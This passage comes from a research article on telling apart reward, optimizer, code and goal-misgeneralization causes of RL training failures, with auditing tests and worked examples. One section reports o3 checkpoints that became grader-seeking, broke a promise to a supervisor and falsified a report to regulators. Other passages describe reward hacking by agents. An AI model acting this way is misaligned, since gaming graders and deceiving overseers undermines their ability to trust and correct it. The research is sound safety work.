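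Larger models hacked more on the highway but less in Yao and colleagues' reward experiments. These results are compatible because different behaviour earned the most written reward in each setting. Under the outcome-only reward, the highest scores require telling risky images from harmless ones, which a larger model can probably do better. On the highway, merging was easy, but finding the exploit took more skill. Greater capability brings a policy closer to the maximum written reward, so its effect on behaviour depends on which behaviour earns that maximum.

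Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used PPO for the traffic and pandemic tasks and other algorithms for the other two. They did not run several algorithms on the same task, so we can't tell from their results which update rule is more prone to reward hacking. They did find that a flaw in the reward can stay harmless until the agent becomes capable enough to exploit it.

### Failed runs that neither explanation covers

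Engineers who debug training runs often trace problems to something other than the reward's design or the update formula. Verma's handbook has a chapter on "Six Non-Algorithm Failures", as well as chapters on infrastructure, software frameworks and contaminated data. In one of Verma's examples, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500 samples, so the mistake was in the measurement, not the model.

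Cases like these support checking the data, the grader and the test before blaming the algorithm. They are weak evidence of how often the algorithm is at fault, because the runs come from one author who used one or a few GPUs and only rewards that a program can check. A large lab that trains on human ratings may see a different mix of failures.

The answer also depends on what counts as the algorithm. An engineer would call a mismatch between the inference and training engines an infrastructure problem, but it changes the average update, so it belongs to the optimizer in the broad sense. Verma's handbook also reports clear algorithmic failures, such as collapses in mixture-of-experts models that token-level ratios caused and GSPO's whole-answer ratio stopped.

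### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct and the optimizer maximizes it. In a 2022 experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both policies earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour the intended one. The two policies behave differently when the coin is elsewhere.

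The usual remedy for this is to vary the training levels so that running right no longer earns the reward. A more accurate reward for collecting coins would not fix it, and neither would an exact gradient. The optimizer may still matter, because when several policies earn the maximum reward, the update rule and the network's starting weights help determine which one training finds. A test that compares only final rewards would not detect this effect.

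Running right can substitute for the intended goal in only one kind of game, whereas in language model training the grader itself can substitute for it in almost every task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward. Reward-seeking is broader than a particular hack, such as skipping difficult tests, which a model can learn as a narrow habit without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

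That makes reward-seeking hard to detect in ordinary tests. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models had learned about the grader and tested whether their behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one coding style and that users preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their own documents attribute to the grader, the grader's supposed preferences influence them more than the users' do.

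The documents need to give the parties opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model acting to please users could look as if it were following the grader.

### Reward-seeking during a production run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. On average across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoints favoured the grader more than the early ones did in all three pairings. Preferences changed comparatively little in the pairings without the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive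 to any document. The shift towards the grader was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

They then tested a choice that matters more. In a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, to adjust for rates near 0% or 100% having less room to change.

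| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after reading about a grader that rewards finishing. Most of the gap therefore comes from the opposite documents, which strongly reduced promise-breaking. The late checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended on what it had learned about the grader. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

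To validate the method, the team trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target on all four tests for the copies trained to please graders and leadership. For the copy trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. If the method is itself biased towards the grader, it would exaggerate the level of reward-seeking in o3, but a constant bias would not explain the rise between checkpoints.

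Models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. On one of the style choices, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and did not find the effect seen in o3. This was a course project on a single model and doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards need not produce measurable reward-seeking.

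Neither study separates the optimizer's effect from the reward's. The o3 experiment compares less training with more training in one run, so its result could depend on the graders, the update rule, the mix of tasks or the model's starting point.

### Which traits does training spread?

To trace the causes further, researchers have begun to model how a trait, such as writing code or reasoning about the grader, becomes more common during training. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's answers has some trait, and a single logistic parameter sets that share. Let Δ be the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of answers without it. One can then work out how fast $q$ changes per unit of step size:

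$$\text{REINFORCE: } q^2(1-q)^2\,\Delta,\qquad \text{natural gradient: } q(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

The reward determines Δ, the starting model determines the initial value of $q$, and the optimizer determines how fast a trait spreads given both. With the same Δ, REINFORCE spreads a trait about 640 times faster when half the answers have it than when 1% do. For the natural gradient, the factor is about 25. Rare traits can therefore stay rare for a long time even if they are highly rewarded, and how long depends on the optimizer. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern, focusing on the model's state before reinforcement learning begins.

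A trait can also spread without causing the reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 33 percentage points more often when it wrote code, so under a reward for correct answers, Δ for writing code is 0.33. Training then favours writing code whether the code produces the right answers or merely accompanies them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a general framework for such questions called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so researchers can test claims that have so far rested mostly on verbal arguments.

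*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind is reinforced by 100 updates, while a general habit of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced by all 1,000. With a hundred kinds of task, each specific trick gets only 10 updates, but the general habit can still get all 1,000.

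In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity of reward-seeking. The slope of that line for a real language model is unknown.

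If the hypothesis holds for real models, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, more varied training, would not discourage reward-seeking. More varied levels would teach the coin-seeking agent to stop habitually running to the right, because the habit would earn it less reward. But a reward-seeking model would lose no reward on more varied tasks, as long as it still predicted correctly what each grader rewards.

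## How could an auditor tell which cause is at work?

Two agents can misbehave in the same way for opposite reasons. This is easy to see in a toy task, where a computer can work out the best policy exactly. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) uses a grid of 25 squares and an agent that learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and moves each one towards the latest reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state, discounted by a factor γ of 0.95. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10. Two pits are only four steps from the start, and falling into one gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. Any other step gives −0.1. Under these rewards, the agent learns to reach the goal.

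Jueng then made the pits pay:

| Pit reward | Value of the pit route | Value of the goal route | Best policy | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | about 4.0 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. When the pit reward is +20, the agent has found the best policy under the written reward, so the reward needs repair. When it is +5, the goal is still worth more, but the agent has failed to find the better route. The pits are closer and end the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth. Jueng at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

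The +5 case is a failure of exploration, which is part of the optimizer in the broad sense. Restoring the original pit penalty would still fix it, and better exploration probably would too. In the original game, the agent learned the best route even when it moved entirely at random during training. Random moves don't depend on the rewards, so such an agent should reach the goal just as often when a pit gives a reward of 5. Since either repair can work, a successful repair doesn't identify the cause. An auditor learns more by checking whether the bad behaviour scores higher than the wanted behaviour under the written reward.

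### Score both behaviours with the written reward

Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model, but an auditor can more easily compare two behaviours. The auditor collects the bad answers, obtains the desired kind of answer to the same prompts, scores both sets with the reward code and compares the averages. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault. If it scores lower, training has failed to find a behaviour that earns more reward. If the scores are equal, the reward favours neither behaviour, so the update rule, the starting model or the training data must have determined which one the model learned.

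In Yao and colleagues' refusal experiments, a deliberately exploitable reward gave its highest score to constant refusal, so a model that always refused under it suggests that the reward is the cause. The outcome-only reward scored refusing only the risky prompts far higher than refusing everything, so a model that refused everything under it would have missed a much better policy.

A model may have failed to learn the wanted behaviour because it couldn't tell the prompts apart, or because it almost never produced that behaviour during training. Sampling from the starting model helps to check the second cause. If one answer in 1,000 shows the wanted behaviour, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers contain an example for training to reinforce.

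The auditor also has to decide whether to compare discounted or undiscounted totals. Suppose a pit in Jueng's grid gives a reward of 8. With discounting, the pit route totals 6.57 and the goal route 6.38. Without discounting, the pit route totals 7.7 and the goal route 9.3. If the designers meant the agent to maximize undiscounted reward, the problem is the discount factor, not the rewards.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists three faults that could each make an agent settle for small treasures worth 1 instead of large ones worth 10. The learning code might clip every reward at 1. The discount factor might be 0.3 instead of 0.99, so that a large treasure two steps further away counts for only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. Or someone might have set the large reward to 1.5. An auditor can narrow down the cause by scoring both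 behaviours twice, first with the rewards the environment returns and then with the values the learner uses after clipping, scaling and discounting. If only the second scoring favours the small treasures, the fault is in the learning code.

This test needs the reward code and samples of both behaviours, but no training run.

### Retrain with different code and different seeds

An auditor could train the same model on the same reward with the same formula, but using a different program. If the behaviour disappears, the likely cause is a coding error or an undocumented setting. If it persists, the cause could still be the reward, the formula, the data or the starting model.

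*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two errors found this way, both affecting the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Training programs often split a large batch into small ones and add up their gradients. DeepSpeed, a library for training on many processors, passed on only the first small batch's gradient when the optimizer ran on the main processor to save graphics memory. OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages, so a token counted for more if it was in a small batch with fewer tokens.

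| Code | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, a separately written library | 53.8 |

Neither error stopped the program, and several published papers compared their new methods with a baseline that the errors had weakened. With correct code, the standard method, supervised training followed by GRPO, averaged 57.0 on mathematics, while the best of the newer methods averaged 53.2.

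A second library is a useful check only if it doesn't share the faulty part. TRL and Llama-Factory can also run on DeepSpeed, so comparing either with OpenRLHF could have failed to reveal the larger error. Llama-Factory and early versions of verl had the same averaging error as OpenRLHF.

The auditor also needs several seeds. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Connect Four players with and without an extra reward that a language model supplied for individual moves. For players built on the language model Qwen, the extra reward lowered the win rate by an average of 5.6 points over three seeds, but the whole loss came from one seed. Over seven more seeds, the effect ranged from −17.2 to +16.7 points and averaged −0.2. An auditor who ran only one seed could have concluded by chance either that the reward was harmful or that it was not.

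Normal scores across several seeds don't show that the code is right. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately corrupted the data passing between simulated control tasks and PPO by delaying observations, zeroing rewards, skipping steps and mislabelling the ends of episodes. Unless every value was wrong, checking that the learning curve improved by a minimum amount caught at most 10% of faulty runs. Comparing the final score with those of ten healthy seeds caught at most 21%. When they zeroed every reward in Pendulum, where rewards are never positive, the log showed a perfect score of 0 while the real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

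An auditor can record every step in both the environment and the trainer, then compare the two records. Gou and Lu tried this in 585 runs, and it caught the fault in all of them. On Pendulum, it added a median of 3% to training time. The method finds only transmission errors. If the environment computes a bad reward and the trainer receives it intact, the two records will match.

Most of the faults that did not show in the curves did little harm to the policy in these tasks. Of the 728 runs with such faults, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below healthy runs. Gou and Lu warn that this may not hold when rewards are sparse or tasks are long, as in most language model training.

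### Train on a reward that carries no information

If a model trained on coin-flip rewards changes in the same direction across many runs, the optimizer is causing the change, provided the grader isn't just rewarding a change of format.

The number of runs needed is a serious obstacle. In the eight random-reward runs from one OLMo-2 checkpoint described earlier, final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 33 points. With that much variation, an auditor would need about 44 runs to estimate the average result with a standard error of 5 points.

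A constant reward is less noisy. In GRPO it makes every advantage zero, so any remaining change must come from something else in the update, such as the KL penalty. In PPO a constant penalty can favour long answers until the critic learns to predict it, so a test with constant reward can reveal a preference for length.

Passing the test doesn't rule out the optimizer as the cause, because some distortions appear only when the reward depends on the answer. GRPO's division by answer length is one of them, because its effect averages out when coin flips decide the reward.

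Luan and colleagues tested whether a reward influences training at all by reversing it. They kept the reward for winning the game and added a rule-based reward for individual moves, with either its normal sign or the sign flipped. Over three seeds, players won 57.2% of games without the extra reward, 46.7% with it and 2.8% with the flipped version. The drop to 2.8% shows that the extra reward reached the learner and had a strong effect, so the normal version can't have failed to help because the code dropped the reward before it reached the learner.

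### Compare the code's update with a known gradient

An auditor can calculate the true gradient of a tiny model exactly, but measuring it for a full-size model takes an enormous number of samples. Ilyas and colleagues used about 10 million even for small robot networks.

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of three tokens and always answers a single prompt with four tokens. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible answers, so a program can calculate the expected reward by multiplying each answer's probability by its reward and adding up the results. Repeating the calculation with each parameter nudged up and down gives the gradient of expected reward without sampling error. If the algorithm samples answers in groups of two, there are 81² = 6,561 possible ordered groups. The auditor runs the real loss code on every group, weights each resulting gradient by the group's probability and adds them up.

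With right-or-wrong rewards, groups of two and answers of equal length, GRPO's first update on each batch should point exactly along the gradient of the success probability. If it doesn't, the code has an error. The auditor can then add larger groups, varying lengths and the KL penalty, one at a time, to see which one turns the update away from the gradient. The auditor can also check the training library's settings. Hugging Face's manual for its library, TRL, warns that dividing by the standard deviation may introduce a bias related to difficulty, and names the setting that turns the division off.

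Three quick checks cover common errors.

To check the averaging, split one batch into small batches in different ways. The total gradient should stay the same.

An auditor can check the KL penalty by giving every answer the same reward and starting from a policy that differs from the reference. The update should then match the gradient of the stated penalty, but with the K1 estimator in the loss, it would average zero.

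An auditor can check the sampling by computing the probability ratios on a fresh batch before the first step. They should all be 1. The check requires the probabilities recorded by the inference engine, since recomputed ones hide any mismatch.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL that checks of this kind could have caught. One option multiplies each token's KL penalty by that token's probability ratio, a correction DeepSeek introduced. When the user also chose ratios for whole answers, the code applied one average ratio to every token. Loss fell, reward rose and benchmark scores looked plausible. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification.

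A small example shows why the loss did not reveal the difference. Suppose an answer has two tokens with penalty estimates of 0.8 and 0. On the first step every ratio is 1, so both versions have the same loss. But the code also differentiates the ratio, which adds a gradient term that weights the tokens by 0.8 and 0 in the per-token version and by 0.4 each in the whole-answer version. The ratio check would pass here too, so an auditor would have to compare gradients to find the difference.

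Nobody knows how many runs the error affected. It could occur only in runs that used both the correction and whole-answer ratios. Hugging Face's example settings for such ratios turn off the KL penalty, so runs that followed them avoided it. Bajaj's formula also divides by the reference model's probability, whereas DeepSeek's correction divides by the probability under the policy that sampled the answer.

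Comparing two libraries can reveal a difference but doesn't show which one is right. Liger-Kernel (2026), a library of faster training code, produced gradients about 100 times as large as TRL's, which revealed that it was leaving out the correction for sampling with a separate engine. TRL was right in that case. In April 2026, however, a contributor proposed changing Liger's per-token ratio to match TRL's whole-answer ratio, which Bajaj calls the error. Liger's own test had passed because its reference code also used a per-token ratio. Only a derivation from the stated objective can show which ratio is right.

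An auditor can sometimes use logs instead of the calculation. According to a description Luan and colleagues had of their older Qwen training, the code weighted each example by its advantage. If so, the loss divided by the negative log-probability should have been negative whenever every example in a batch had the same negative advantage. In one such batch the advantage was −1.70, but the ratio was +0.25, and all 1,400 logged ratios lay between 0.25 and 1.25. No batch had a negative overall weight, and the model had been imitating a teacher's moves with varying strength.

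The same audit found faults that neither a better reward nor an exact gradient would fix. The program looked up the extra reward in a table of stored scores, and in the first training runs only 34% to 43% of lookups returned a score. In one game, the model chose a full column three times in a row. The program then played a different column and lost, although two legal moves would have won immediately.

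### Change the situation

An agent that has learned the wrong goal, like the one that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin, can pass every test it has been given. To find the problem, the auditor has to build situations where the intended goal and the suspected substitute require different behaviour, such as levels with the coin placed away from the right-hand end.

An agent that skilfully pursues the substitute has probably learned the wrong goal, while one that behaves erratically may just lack practice. Rachum and colleagues propose a case in which an agent learns to cool a data centre in summer and then has to do it in winter. The code contains no error, and a bad result alone wouldn't show whether the agent has the wrong goal or has never learned to handle cold weather.

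This test needs only the finished model and control over its inputs, but it can be hard to know what to vary. An auditor who doesn't know that the coin was always on the right during training, for example, has little reason to move it. For reward-seeking, the substitute is the grader's preference, and Højmark and colleagues' method for testing it requires training the model further.

### Applying the tests to growing answers

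Suppose a language model trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards writes longer and longer answers, and the developer wants to know why.

The auditor can begin by asking the trained model for shorter answers to the same questions. If accuracy stays at 60% when the average length falls from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, both lengths get the same average reward, and something else caused the growth. If accuracy falls to 52%, the longer answers get more reward, and the extra length may be useful. Easy and hard questions need separate comparisons, because an average over both could hide a difference. If a reward model scores the answers, the auditor can test whether it rewards length itself by adding filler to finished answers.

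The auditor can check the loss next by running the gradient comparison on a tiny model with answers of different lengths. This would quickly show whether the code divides by answer length, but not how much that division matters in the full run. To measure that, the developer has to retrain over several seeds with the division switched off and everything else unchanged. Switching to Dr. GRPO wouldn't isolate the cause, because it also drops the division by the standard deviation.

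Logging the lengths of right and wrong answers separately helps, because dividing by length tends to shorten right answers. If right answers to easy questions are also getting longer, the model may have carried over a habit from hard questions. The auditor can test this by training a copy of the model without the hard questions.

A run with random rewards would not reveal the effect of the division, but it could show whether clipping pushes the model toward long answers if those were already more likely.

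The table lists the tests in logical order, but in practice it makes sense to start with scoring and the tiny model, because neither needs a large training run.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score both behaviours | Bad behaviour scores higher | Reward | Reward code, sample answers |
| | Bad behaviour scores lower | Optimizer, poor exploration or limited ability | |
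| | Equal scores | Update rule, starting model or data | |
| Retrain with other code and several seeds | Behaviour disappears | Coding error or undocumented setting | Starting model, data, reward code, computing power |
| | Behaviour persists | Reward, formula, starting model or data | |
| Train on random rewards, many runs | Consistent change | Optimizer, or a flaw in the grading | Starting model, prompts, training code, computing power |
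| | No consistent change | Undecided | |
| Compare gradients on a tiny model | Update differs from the stated gradient | Formula or code | Training code and settings |
| | Update matches | Reward, or an effect that needs the full system | |
| Change the situation | Model skilfully pursues a substitute | Wrongly learned goal | Finished model, knowledge of the training situations |
| | Model behaves erratically | Gaps in training | |

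Several causes can be at work in one run. A reward model might score longer answers higher while the loss also makes wrong answers longer, so an auditor who finds one cause still has reason to test for others.

### How well diagnosis works

Engineers often start from symptoms. If the reward rises while test scores fall, Verma's handbook recommends checking the components of the reward first. If outputs change after a speedup, it recommends comparing the sampler's probabilities with the uncompressed model's.

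In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how well a program can identify the cause. They injected 16 types of fault into language model training on an arithmetic task, including reward hacking, frozen updates and overlong answers. The program then diagnosed the faults from training records such as reward, entropy, KL divergence and answer length. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when the program misses faults or raises false alarms.

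| Task | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 88.0% | 73.9% |
| Name its type | 85.5% | 42.2% |

Random guessing among 16 types would score about 6%, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. The program's attempts to repair the faults succeeded in 46% of cases.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs in which the fault had left its expected signature in the records, but the TRL error left no signature. Only 11 of the 779 runs were healthy, so the benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms. Some of the fault types are symptoms rather than causes. For example, "responses too long" is easy to recognize, but recognizing it doesn't tell a developer whether to change the reward or the loss.

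All these runs also used one task and one training library. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* examines this weakness across 38 programs, using 5,542 training records with injected faults. It notes that researchers rarely test learned diagnosis tools on programs that were not in the tools' training data.

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark to measure whether explanations of an agent's behaviour help with repairs. An AI coding agent receives a broken agent and one explanation method, such as a summary of key moments or a breakdown of the reward by source. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair recovers. If a healthy agent scores 100, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the result is 0.75. One control group gets no explanation, and another is told what the fault is.

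The benchmark has a published design and hypotheses but no results, so nobody yet knows which methods help. One hypothesis is that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. The coding agent also never has to name the cause. In Jueng's +5 case, the agent could earn full marks by lowering the pit reward without noticing the poor exploration.

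Earlier evidence is encouraging for simple faults. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they viewed images of how the game would have to change for the agent to act differently. For language models, they cite the less encouraging AuditBench study, which found that tools that do well in isolation often fail to help an AI investigator.

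Luan and colleagues haven't measured how many faults their procedure misses or how often it raises a false alarm. They have also audited only their own systems, in three games.

### What an outsider can find out

An outsider with only the finished model can change the situation and watch what the model does, but can't run most of the other tests. They might instead try to infer the objective from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is close to optimal.

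That assumption fails when the optimizer is at fault. An auditor who knew the other rewards in Jueng's grid and watched the +5 agent walk into the pit would infer a pit reward of at least 7.774, and so would wrongly attribute a failure of exploration to the reward. Luan and colleagues mention a Bayesian version, the Alignment Auditor, which also estimates how uncertain the inferred objective is. This helps when several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, but not when the agent was never close to optimal.

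*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, which shows a language model answers from successive training checkpoints and asks it what is changing. The method keeps the proposed objective that best explains the reward, such as conciseness, and repeats the process on the part of the reward that remains unexplained. The resulting weighted list captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case, it revealed that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts.

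Obj-Disco describes which behaviours the reward favours, so it can't directly detect a behaviour that the optimizer makes more common even though it isn't rewarded. But if answers get steadily longer over the checkpoints and length doesn't help explain the reward, the optimizer or the starting model becomes a more likely cause. The method requires the whole series of checkpoints and the reward scores, which outsiders seldom have.

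Developers may also be unable to afford to retrain a large model several times. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) proposes using small stand-ins for large mixture-of-experts models. Reducing the precision of the sampler's probabilities widened the gap between the engines and raised the KL divergence in both the small and the large model. Small models are less suitable for studying reward hacking. In Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's traffic task, only agents with large networks found the exploit, so testing a small stand-in would have missed it.

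A developer could make outside audits much more informative without releasing the model's weights. Auditors could run the scoring test with the reward code and a sample of scored answers, and the gradient comparison with the training code. Even a log of losses, log-probabilities and advantages can be enough to expose a wrong update, as it was for Luan and colleagues.
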